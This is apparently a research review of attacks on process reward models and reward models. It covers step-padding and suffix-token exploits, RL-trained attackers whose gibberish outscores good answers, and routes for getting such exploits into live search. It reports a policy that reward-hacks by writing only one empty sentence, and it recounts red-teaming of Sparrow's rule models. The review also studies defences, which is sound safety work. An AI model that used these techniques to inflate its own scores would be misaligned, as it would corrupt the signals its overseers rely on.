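Narrow score margins in the search logs are a useful warning sign, and an operator can check them without knowing any correct answers. On one biology question, the path to a wrong answer outscored the path to the right one by 0.009 (−3.0405 versus −3.0496). Across 2,770 selections in that subject, the top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart 44% of the time. With a small set of solved problems, the operator can also compare search widths 1 and 2, and leave search off if width 2 does no better.

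A trained PRM can also do harm when the questions differ from its training data. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open PRM that judges whether steps are correct. The policy was a small maths model from the same family, and the beam search kept five partial solutions with five candidate steps for each. The paper treated MATH as similar to the PRM's training data and the other four benchmarks as different from it. The last row of the table uses a scorer that instead predicts eventual success.

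| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench (harder maths) | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Knights & Knaves (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| Majority vote of 25 answers | 76.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| Beam search on step correctness | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| Beam search on predicted success | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 |

Beam search guided by step correctness did worse than the policy's first answer on the three benchmarks outside maths, and the gap on ScienceQA was 11 points. It also used about 34 times as many tokens as a single answer.

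Beam search on step correctness sometimes became less accurate with more computation. In a separate test with 100 problems from each benchmark, Fadeeva and colleagues raised the beam width and the number of candidates together from 1 to 8. Accuracy held up on MATH but began to fall at a width of about 5 on OlympiadBench and about 3 on ScienceQA.

### Correct steps that lead nowhere

One problem from these tests shows how a PRM can misdirect a search without misjudging any step. The problem defines a sequence x₁, x₂ and so on that starts at a positive whole number a, with each later term equal to twice the previous one plus 1. It asks for the largest k for which the numbers 2^x₁ − 1 through 2^xₖ − 1 can all be prime. The answer is 2. Beam search kept choosing steps that calculated more terms, up to the twenty-first, and never got to the question about primes. These steps were correct, and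 the PRM scored almost all of them at 1.000.

The search ranked each path by the product of its step scores. No score can exceed 1, so adding a step can never raise the product. A trivial step that scores 1.000 leaves the product unchanged, while any real argument risks lowering it. In an abridged version of a correct solution to the same problem, the four steps scored between 0.90 and 0.99, so their product was about 0.79. The pointless list of terms scored 0.999. Nobody designed this exploit, but a policy will write such steps often enough for a search to find them.

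To deal with this, Fadeeva and colleagues trained a second scorer from the same PRM to predict whether a partial solution would reach the right answer. They labeled each partial solution in the training data by sampling ten continuations of it. Beam search with this scorer beat a single answer on all five benchmarks (last row of the table). Much of the earlier damage therefore came from what the PRM measured, not only from how widely the system searched.

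The new scorer also makes mistakes. In one problem, Hannah flips two coins and Otto flips five, and the task is to find the probability that Hannah gets more heads. The policy correctly listed three cases but then wrote the same calculation for each. The scorer's predicted chance of success rose from 0.62 to 0.90 during this solution.

### Edits that raise the score

Researchers have also altered solutions on purpose to see which changes a PRM rewards. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, had Llama-3-70B write 5,000 solutions to 1,000 maths problems and planted an error in half of them. After removing unusable cases they had 4,687. They then made three kinds of edit, none of which changed the final answer:

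- inserting restatements, such as a summary of the progress so far;
- reordering steps that don't depend on each other;
- adding confident phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition".

The table shows how often each edit raised a solution's score by more than 10%. It also gives the correlation between score and correctness before any edits, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

| PRM | Original correlation | Restatements | Reordering | Confident phrases |
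|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.38 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.43 | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| RLHFlow | 0.10 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Skywork | 0.41 | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.40 | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |

Math-Shepherd and Skywork were most sensitive to the order of the steps, while the Qwen and DeepSeek models were most sensitive to padding. Qwen's PRM was the most accurate on unedited solutions, but its scores were also the easiest to inflate by adding restatements. RLHFlow hardly reacted to any of the edits, but its scores had little relation to correctness even without them.

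Some of the Qwen result comes from the scoring rule. Shihab and colleagues averaged the step scores for every model, and an average rises whenever the inserted steps score above it. For example, an eight-step solution with one wrong step that scores 0.1 and seven other steps that score 0.9 has an average of 0.8. Adding eight restatements that score 0.95 raises the average to 0.875. The lowest score stays at 0.1, provided the padding doesn't change how the PRM scores the original steps.

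Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used the lowest step score for the Qwen model and the last step score for Skywork, to match how each was trained. Their study has three tiers of increasing pressure, starting with edits like those above. Rewording steps or changing how wordy they were moved the average score by 0.04 or less. Other edits should have lowered the scores sharply:

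| Edit | Average change, Qwen-7B | Average change, Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers in the question, same solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| An unfounded assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question deleted | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Skywork penalized unfounded assumptions only slightly. Tiwari and colleagues also paired solutions with unrelated questions, and neither PRM's scores seemed to depend much on the question. They write that Skywork reliably detected the mismatch and Qwen mostly missed it, but their summary statistics show a larger average drop in score for Qwen (0.32 against 0.20), so it's unclear which model does better.

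Shihab and colleagues tried three detectors on Math-Shepherd, and all of them missed most edited solutions. The best combined the PRM with a general language model as a critic and used the lower of their two scores. It caught 19% of padded solutions and 34% of reordered ones, and falsely flagged 5% to 6% of unedited ones. A length penalty caught 13% and 22%. Both detectors compare the edited solution's score with the original's, which a live system doesn't have. The third method, which abstains when a score falls outside the normal range, caught nothing. As defined, it reacts only to unusually low scores, so it could not catch inflated ones.

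### Tokens optimised against the PRM

In the second tier of their study, Tiwari and colleagues searched for a string of tokens that would raise the score of any flawed solution. With full access to the PRMs' weights, they could calculate how a small change to the string would change the score. They began with a blend of possible tokens at each position, then adjusted the blends over 1,000 rounds to increase the score, gradually narrowing each blend to one real token. Other researchers have run similar searches against reward models that score whole answers.

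The team optimised the strings on eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American maths competition, and tested them on eight flawed solutions to AIME 2025 problems. The table shows the average scores on the test solutions.

| PRM | No added tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.305 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.320 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.287 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

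A single 100-token string tripled Skywork-1.5B's scores for solutions that weren't used to find the string. The strings consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Small changes to a successful string often left the score high, so an attacker wouldn't need to reproduce it exactly.

The larger Skywork model was harder to fool, and the attack on Qwen failed. With only eight solutions in each set, the small differences for these two models could be chance. The search also seems to have been weak. On the eight solutions used for optimisation, adding 100 tokens lowered the Qwen score from 0.658 to 0.437. For Skywork-7B, 100 tokens did slightly worse than 50, although a longer string gives the attacker more options. A better search might succeed against both models.

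The scoring rule probably gives Qwen some protection. A PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so anything added at the end can't change the scores of earlier steps. If the system uses the lowest step score as the total, a suffix can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. The team therefore had to insert the tokens between the question and the solution for Qwen. With Skywork, the last step decides the total, so a suffix can change it regardless of how the PRM scored the earlier steps.

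Nobody ran these strings inside a live search. An attacker would need the PRM's weights or a close substitute to find such a string, and would then have to get it into the reasoning that the PRM scores, perhaps by getting the policy to copy it from the prompt.

### A policy trained on the PRM

The third tier provides evidence about training rather than live use. Tiwari and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small policy (1.5 billion parameters) on AIME 2024 problems, with the PRM's score as the only reward. With Skywork-1.5B as the PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. The policy could solve very few AIME problems to begin with, so it had little chance to earn a high reward through correct solutions.

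To find out what the policy had learned, the team had its solutions to AIME 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained one, and 0.472 for the trained policy's reworded solutions. So about 43% of the improvement in score depended on phrasing alone. The rest remained after rewording, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, because an elaborate wrong argument would also keep its score when reworded.

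With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mistakes, so a PRM that checks for mistakes does not lower its score.

Beam search exposed the same weakness in the same PRM with the list of terms. The padding results also suggest this weakness, though the averaging rule inflates them. A live search can choose only from what its policy writes, and a policy without special training wouldn't normally stop after the opening sentence. But ordinary policies often write empty remarks and restatements, so this exploit can appear without special training.

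### Going back a step

Ordinary beam search can't undo a bad choice once it has dropped the alternatives. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that can. The paper begins with guided sampling, a form of guided decoding that multiplies the policy's probabilities by the score itself.

Even here, small errors add up. In one of their examples, a policy generates random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the aim is to sample uniformly from the strings without a c. Suppose the scorer is perfect except that it overrates by 10% any partial string that ends in a. Guided sampling will then choose the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. For strings of ten letters, the results differ from the target by only about 6% in total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For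 a thousand letters, the distance is about 55%.

Their method, VGB, treats generation as a random walk that can move backwards. At each move it either adds a step or deletes the latest one, with these weights:

- adding a step: the policy's probability for the step × the score of the longer solution;
- deleting the latest step: the score of the current solution.

When the current solution's score is accurate, it equals the average score of its possible continuations, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and the walk is equally likely to go forwards or back. If the scorer overrates the current solution by 50%, the chance of going back rises to 60%. An inflated score makes the walk more likely to enter a bad path and, in the same proportion, more likely to leave it, so the two effects cancel over a long walk.

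Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the finished answers come as close to the target distribution as the operator wants if the scores of partial solutions are always within a fixed factor of the truth and the system can check finished answers exactly. The number of moves in a walk grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. Many walks end partway through an answer and have to start again, so the total computation grows roughly with the cube of the length.

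A deliberate exploit violates the first condition, because any positive score the PRM gives to a partial solution with no chance of success is too high by an infinite factor. An exact final check, such as a proof checker, still prevents a wrong final answer, but the walk may spend a very long time on partial solutions that can't succeed. Without that check, a wrong solution that also exploits the scorer at the end will be accepted.

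The experiments were small and involved no attacker. The tasks included completing strings of matching brackets, writing test cases for a Python function and writing English without the letter e. On the Python task, the lengths of VGB's answers were closer to the target distribution than those of guided sampling's answers (an error of 70 against 92), and the two methods did about equally well on two other measures. VGB generally needed more computation.

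### Accepting steps at random

The method that Fadeeva and colleagues propose, verifier-guided self-consistency, never picks the highest-scoring step outright. It combines the PRM's score for correctness, V, with the predicted chance of success, Q, and works as follows:

1. Draw a next step from the policy and accept it with probability (V × Q)^α, where α sets how much the scores matter.
2. If the step is rejected, draw another, up to five in total.
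3. If all five fail, choose one of them at random, favouring those with higher scores.
4. Continue until the solution is complete, write five solutions this way and return the most common final answer.

With α at 10, the method averaged 63.1% across the five benchmarks, compared with 47.9% for a single answer and 46.0% for beam search on step correctness. The strongest competitor, beam search on predicted success followed by a majority vote, averaged 60.7% and used about a quarter less computation.

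The team also added random noise to the scores, and the new method usually lost less accuracy than beam search. Random noise is a mild test, because the errors an attacker causes all push the scores in the same direction. One failure they describe is closer to this kind of consistent error. A question asks whether the word "pink" would be on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". The correct answer is yes, because "pink" falls between them alphabetically, and a plain majority vote got it right. The PRM gave higher scores to solutions based on whether the words were related in meaning, which led the system to answer no.

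The limit of five draws restricts how often an exploit can succeed. Suppose 1% of the policy's next steps are exploits with perfect scores. Five draws include at least one of them 4.9% of the time, so the method can accept one at most 4.9% of the time at any given step. A beam search with 25 candidates would find and keep one 22% of the time. Over ten steps, though, the five-draw method's chance of accepting at least one exploit can reach about 40%. If a prompt made 10% of the next steps exploits, the maximum would rise to 41% per step. The final vote helps only if the affected solutions disagree about the answer.

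A system can also keep the reward model out of the search until the end. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, analyse a beam search that ranks partial answers by how likely the policy is to write them, discards rare continuations, and applies a reward model only to the finished candidates. An exploit can then affect only one round of selection instead of many. Their guarantees assume that the best answer is more likely than its rivals at every stage, but the fact that Llama and Mistral performed worse with perplexity suggests that the policy's own confidence can be a poor guide.

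### Training against invented mistakes

All of these methods leave the PRM's faults in place. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, try to remove them by training the PRM against an opponent. A second language model, the generator, takes a correct step and rewrites it to contain an error. The generator earns a point if the PRM accepts the faulty step, gets nothing if the PRM catches it, and loses a point if the rewritten step is still correct. The PRM gains a point for each correct judgement and loses one for each mistake. An automatic comparison with a reference solution determines whether a step is wrong, so the method needs no human labels for individual steps.

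The two models take turns, each training for five updates while the other stays fixed. Half of the PRM's training examples are correct steps, and half are errors from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect older kinds of error. In one dice problem, the generator first miscounted the odd faces and eventually learned to take a plain average where the problem needed a weighted one.

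Juneja and colleagues used the finished PRM, called APRM, to guide four language models on five maths benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest rival PRM, but the individual results in their paper average only about 2.3 points. APRM gained about 5 points on OlympiadBench but lost nearly 1 on MATH500, the benchmark closest to its training data. This pattern fits the idea that varied mistakes help a PRM to generalise.

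In their main experiments, Juneja and colleagues measured problem-solving accuracy and agreement with human labels, and they used APRM as a reward for training another model. Better accuracy doesn't establish resistance to attack, and they did not train a fresh generator against the finished PRM or search for tokens that inflate its scores. The training run comes closest to testing resistance. It raised the MATH500 score of Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, from 76.8% to 86.8%, but the rival PRM also raised it to 83.0%, so the training wasn't enough to make either PRM fail.

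None of these papers tests a defence inside a live search against an attacker who knows how the defence works. Against APRM, such an attacker could start with solutions that apply a theorem without checking its conditions, such as a test for alternating series used on a series that doesn't alternate. The PRM repeatedly accepted solutions like these. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely produced such mistakes, so the PRM had little training in catching them.

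## Reward models that score gibberish above good answers

A reward model that ranks ordinary answers well can still give its highest scores to text that no reader would recognize as an answer. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for such text. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available reward model that ranked first at the time on RewardBench 2, an accuracy test for reward models.

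The attack uses a second language model, the attacker, to answer a prompt. A fixed rule swaps the answer's tokens for others so that the text loses its meaning, and the target reward model scores the result. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacker to make high-scoring results more likely. The procedure uses only the scores, so it doesn't need the target's weights.

Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested it on 100 others, with eight responses to each. They counted a response as a success if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The table also covers a second target, a Skywork reward model built on Qwen instead of Llama.

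| Response | Llama-based target, mean score | Success rate | Qwen-based target, mean score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answers | +17.48 | n/a | +8.12 | n/a |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Attack, first swapping rule | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack, second swapping rule | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's response repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat" among fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 13-point lead means annotators would choose the story only about twice in a million comparisons.

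### What the random-token control rules out

The high scores came from particular patterns that the attacker found during training. The Llama-based reward model doesn't give high scores to everything unlike its training data, since none of the random token sequences beat a GPT-5 answer. The swapping rule doesn't explain the high scores either. With the second rule, the attacker's responses averaged −18.15 before the attacker was trained, and about 1% of them succeeded.

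The control does not rule out the explanation that the reward model generally overrates long repetitive text. The successful responses repeat the same fragments many times, which random sequences almost never do. A control made of random fragments repeated many times would test this explanation.

Length matters too, at least for the first swapping rule on the Llama-based model. When Zhang and colleagues cut the responses to 1,792 tokens, the average score was only about +7, well below GPT-5's. At the full 2,048 tokens, it was more than +30. Shorter exploits may still exist, because the attacker received scores only for complete responses and so wasn't trained to make shorter versions work.

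### Why a top benchmark rank did not predict robustness

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, maths and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one right answer above three wrong ones. The Llama-based Skywork model averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% in the area that tests whether a reward model prefers answers that address the question, although gibberish that doesn't address the question can fool it.

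The benchmark does predict how well a reward model works during ordinary use. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a 0.87 correlation with the accuracy of their picks.

But the wrong answers in RewardBench 2 come from people or from language models writing normally. The score is an average over a fixed list of answers, while an attacker needs to find only one text that the reward model badly overrates and can search anywhere for it. Adding random gibberish to the list wouldn't have helped, since the Skywork model already gives random gibberish low scores. To measure robustness, a benchmark would have to include an attack and record how much searching it takes to find a text that outscores a good answer.

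Malik and colleagues themselves warn against relying on accuracy alone, though their concern is training. They used 17 reward models to train a policy. Among those that suited the policy, models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar results.

### How gibberish could become a candidate

Zhang and colleagues present their result as a danger for training, because training can move a policy's weights towards whatever scores well. A live system with fixed weights can return only what its policy writes. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) makes this point about best-of-N, which only ranks responses that the base policy has generated. Neither paper tested gibberish on a live selector, so the threat to live systems rests on argument rather than experiment.

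On ordinary prompts the threat looks negligible. If a policy wrote a gibberish exploit once in a trillion answers, best-of-N with a thousand candidates would return one at most once in a billion queries. A policy that briefly lapsed into nonsense probably wouldn't win either, given how poorly the shortened exploits scored. Something else would have to put the exploit among the candidates, and there are a few ways this could happen:

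- **Copying.** A user or a web page could supply the string and get the policy to repeat it. A user gains little from receiving gibberish, so this would mainly be useful if the string also raised the score of harmful text placed next to it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such mixtures. An outsider who only wanted to spoil other people's answers wouldn't need the mixture to work.
- **Strong guidance.** Guided decoding can favour tokens that the policy considers very unlikely. With w at 1, a 14-point advantage in score outweighs odds of a million to one. But the shortest openings of the exploits had negative scores on average, so token-by-token guidance would tend to steer away from them.
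- **An untrusted policy.** Suppose a service collects answers from several companies' models and returns the one with the highest score. A company could train its model against a copy of the reward model and submit exploits directly. One pass through 10,000 prompts with eight responses each takes 80,000 scores, which is easy on a private copy but conspicuous on someone else's service.
- **Earlier training.** If the developer trained the policy on the same reward model, the policy may already write that model's exploits.

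An operator could try rejecting any candidate to which an ordinary language model assigns very low probability. Averaging that probability over the whole text might not work, because these exploits are repetitive and language models predict repetition easily. The check would instead have to examine the least predictable stretches. It would also not catch exploits written in normal language.

### Exploits in readable language

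In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, but without swapping its tokens. Their method, Adv-RM, uses the target reward model and a second one. It rewards the attacker for responses that the target scores above the average ordinary answer but the second model scores very low. The second model's low score is a sign that the response is bad.

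The team attacked three reward models near the top of the original RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the attacker's response and a judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method, and two language models judged a larger set.

| Target | Typical exploit | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge |
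|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeats the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Nonsense in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | No punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

An older attack that swaps words for synonyms succeeded only 13% to 20% of the time by human judgement. The 24% figure is probably too low, since Bukharin and colleagues note that the exploits may fool the judges as well. The target and the judge here both come from the Llama family and may share some faults.

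A policy could produce some of these exploits quite easily. A user can ask for an answer without punctuation, or ask the chatbot to restate the question, and most chatbots will comply. However, the experiment doesn't establish how well such requests would work, because the attacker had thousands of chances to refine its responses, and a missing full stop may be only part of what raised the score.

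*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies smaller edits that don't change the content of either of two answers but reverse which one the reward model prefers. Its targets include the Llama-based Skywork model. For one kind of edit, the researchers calculated which words affected the score most and had GPT-4o reword the text at those points until the preference flipped. This method requires the reward model's weights. Another kind only adds a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one.

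For example, one question was when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The reward model correctly scored August 2, 1776 above July 4. After the researchers added "This response may be harmful or misleading" to the correct answer and called the wrong one helpful and safe, the model scored July 4 higher.

Policies write sentences like these without any attacker, since chatbots often add warnings to good medical or legal advice. When a reward model ranks several candidate answers, it might place a correct one lower because it includes a warning. But the experiment changed both answers at once, so it doesn't separate the effect of the warning from that of the reassurance.

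The researchers then tried to detect and correct the reversals without retraining the reward model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's internal activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. On a set of harmlessness comparisons for the Skywork model, a classifier using these features correctly identified 94.6% of pairs as reworded or unedited, compared with 50.9%, about chance, when it used the raw activations.

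Correcting the scores was harder. A small add-on that adjusts the score according to the features restored the right preference in 81% of pairs with added phrases but only 21% of reworded pairs. It also reversed about 4% to 6% of preferences that had been right. On questions about common misconceptions, it restored the right preference in 92% of pairs with added phrases and 52% of reworded pairs. The edits in these tests targeted the uncorrected reward model, so an attacker could search again for edits that work with the correction in place.

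### Finding failures and retraining

Adversarial training changes the reward model itself. In full, it is a loop:

1. Attack the reward model to find responses that it misjudges.
2. Pair each one with a response that should have won or lost against it.
3. Retrain the reward model with these pairs added to its data.
4. Attack the new reward model, and go back to step 2 if the attack still works.

A developer who doesn't train a new attacker against the finished model learns at most that the old exploits have stopped working. Juneja and colleagues used a similar loop for process reward models but skipped this step.

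Bukharin and colleagues did carry out the fourth step. They kept responses that the target scored above average and on which the two reward models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each one with a good ordinary answer and marked the ordinary answer as better, so no human had to label the pairs. The team added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data, retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

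This is better evidence than most defences have, but it covers only one kind of attack. Adv-RM finds responses on which two reward models disagree, so it misses responses that both overrate, and retraining doesn't correct those errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest training against the gibberish from their attack as future work, but they tested no defence. It is unclear whether a reward model retrained with Adv-RM would resist their attack.

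Policies trained on the hardened reward model also kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual before quality fell. Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the benchmark barely reflected the large increase in resistance to this attack. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the trained policies worse, possibly because the exploits were too similar.

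Bukharin and colleagues put the compute for their method at 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for the standard process. Both totals include 192 GPU-hours for training the final policy, which an operator doesn't need if they only want a reward model to score outputs during use. Without that step, the reward model takes 480 GPU-hours instead of 32, or fifteen times as many. That is still modest for a large company, but an operator would have to repeat the training after every substantial change to the reward model.

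In July 2025, Pathmanathan and Huang published REFORM, a search that takes less compute and uses guided decoding to find a reward model's mistakes. To find bad answers with high scores, it starts with a policy trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad answers. At each token, the search considers the policy's five most likely choices and favours those that raise the reward model's score. To find good answers with low scores, it uses a policy that tends to write good answers and favours tokens that lower the score.

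The limit of five choices per token keeps the text close to what a policy would naturally write, so this search is more relevant to live use than a search for gibberish. The limit also causes the search to miss some failures. With ten or more choices per token, the search found more bad answers that the reward model overrated, but they were less readable.

REFORM labels each response according to which policy wrote it, so whatever the well-behaved policy writes counts as good, even if the guidance has damaged the text. One prompt asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The reward model gave −3.56 to a rambling refusal full of misspellings and 0.73 to a suggestion that could cause an allergic reaction. REFORM labels the refusal as the better answer, which is right about safety but also teaches the reward model to overlook garbled writing. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that readability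 should come mainly from the policy. That may be reasonable when the policy reliably writes clean text, but it protects less against a user who can make the policy write something strange.

They ran the search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, added the new examples to the training data, and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Fine-tuning the existing model on the new examples, instead of retraining it, cut accuracy on the second dataset to about 52%, close to guessing. In a best-of-16 test, the retrained model selected answers that were slightly less harmful than the original model's and equally readable.

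To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang made four fixed kinds of change to the answers: padding, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling them. The retrained models held up better on average, but slightly worse against capitalisation. The paper doesn't report the fourth step, running the search again on the retrained models.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combines several kinds of adversarial training. The paper reports that policies trained on the hardened reward models stayed closer to their starting point and did better in comparisons than policies trained on the ordinary ones. As with Adv-RM, these results show benefits for training but don't show how the hardened models would perform as live selectors under attack.

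### Ensembles and the errors they share

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, usually by averaging them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of five-model ensemble in best-of-N. In the first kind, which takes less compute to train, the members start from the same pretrained language model and differ only in the random seed for their preference training. In the second, each member also has its own pretraining run.

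On a summarisation task, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the policy's ordinary output 85.3% of the time. The ensemble with shared pretraining reached 87.3%, and the one with separate pretraining reached 90%. All the members had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but two reward models with different pretraining chose different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. Accuracy on familiar answers doesn't determine how a reward model will score unfamiliar ones, which is another reason not to infer much about exploits from a benchmark rank.

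Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, so two members of an ensemble can agree completely even if one scores every answer several points higher. This offset doesn't change which answer has the highest average, but it can distort the median or the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained every member to keep its scores centred near zero. Taking the minimum generally did worse than the alternatives, although it might seem the safest choice against an exploit.

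The ensembles still had faults that all their members shared. When the team trained a chat policy on an ensemble, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, against 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

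Those examples come from training, which can move a policy much further from its original behavior than best-of-N can. But best-of-N selection during use can easily trigger a fault that involves something as common as list formatting. If a policy wrote lists 8% of the time, 16 candidates would include at least one list on 74% of queries, and an ensemble that overrated lists would tend to pick it.

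Disagreement between the members of an ensemble doesn't reveal an error they all share. Suppose each member's score is the sum of the true quality, a shared error, and an individual error. Subtracting one member's score from another's cancels the quality and the shared error, leaving only the individual errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about searches that return the answer with the highest ensemble score. If five members all overrate an exploit by ten points, their scores will be identical, so the ensemble will appear confident.

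Even when members do disagree, the signal may be weak. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation between disagreement and true quality for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative one for their exploits (−0.70). Subtracting points for every disagreement would mostly add noise on normal queries. Acting only on very large disagreements would be more sensible.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that improvements in the proxy reward carry over to the true reward when the two are close on average over the policy's own answers. It uses this result to explain why averaging reward models helps. Tests on ordinary prompts don't guarantee that the two rewards will be close on a prompt that draws unusual answers from the policy.

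Using models from different developers may reduce the shared errors, but it doesn't remove them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average judgement of four language models from four organisations as the reward. As training went on, that average kept rising while accuracy on school maths problems fell.

Adv-RM's exploits transferred only weakly from the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. These results seem to be limited evidence that ensembles would resist attack, because Adv-RM searched for responses that a second reward model scored low, which favoured exploits that don't transfer. An attacker facing an ensemble would aim for a high combined score instead. The gibberish attack needs only one number per response, so an ensemble's average would work just as well, although Zhang and colleagues attacked only single reward models.

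## Human attackers against live safety scorers

The attacks described so far came mostly from search algorithms and trained models, but people have also attacked live safety scorers. The early documented case is Sparrow, a 2022 DeepMind chatbot that answered questions with help from Google Search and used two reward models to choose each reply (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*).

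### How Sparrow chose a reply

Sparrow wrote eight candidate replies for each turn. Four came from the conversation alone. For the other four, it wrote two search queries, took two results from each, and wrote one reply from each result. A preference model then scored how much annotators would like each reply, and a rule model estimated the probability that Sparrow had followed each of its rules. The system returned the reply with the highest combined score:

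score = e^P / (e^P + e^A) × (R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ)^(1/n)

Here P is the reply's preference score, A is the average preference score on a validation set, and Rᵢ is the estimated probability that Sparrow followed rule i. The first factor, again the Bradley-Terry formula, gives the probability that annotators would prefer this reply to an average one. The second is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

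A single violation lowers the geometric mean only slightly, so the formula is weakest against someone who concentrates on one rule. If a reply almost certainly breaks one of the 23 rules DeepMind used in training (R = 0.01) and follows the others perfectly, its geometric mean is 0.01^(1/23), or about 0.82, which reduces its score by only 18%. It would still beat a fully compliant reply of average appeal if annotators preferred it to an average reply more than 61% of the time.

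In DeepMind's test, a paid participant received one rule for each conversation, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and tried to get Sparrow to break it. The same participant then judged whether Sparrow had broken it. Participants succeeded in 8% of conversations.

Sparrow's training and reranking did not fix the rules against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons:

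- Searches often found convincing pages to support a medical or financial answer, or even a stereotype, because the team did not block forums.
- The team collected less data on these rules to protect the participants' well-being.
- Many of the annotators behind the preference model had never worked on the rules, so they may have unknowingly chosen replies that broke them.

The preference model gave high scores to factual replies with clear supporting evidence. A well-sourced answer to a medical question could therefore gain more points for its sources than it lost for breaking the rule, even if nobody had planted a misleading page.

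Separate rules made violations easier to detect. In a comparison using the same 538 conversations, a classifier that checked each rule had an AUC of 0.85, while one that judged harm in general had an AUC of 0.77. Annotators also agreed with each other more about specific rules (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than about general harm (0.37). But when participants looked for any kind of harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that no specific rule covered.

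### What reranking added to training

DeepMind compared three policies: a language model with a prompt showing good behaviour, the same model fine-tuned on good conversations, and a version trained further by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used the same kinds of reward model as the reranking.

Reranking made annotators prefer the replies of all three policies more often. Training improved resistance to attack most clearly, since both trained policies broke fewer rules than the prompted one. The policy trained by reinforcement learning, with best-of-eight reranking, did best on preference and resistance together. The 8% figure therefore describes the whole system and doesn't establish how well the live reward models would protect an untrained policy.

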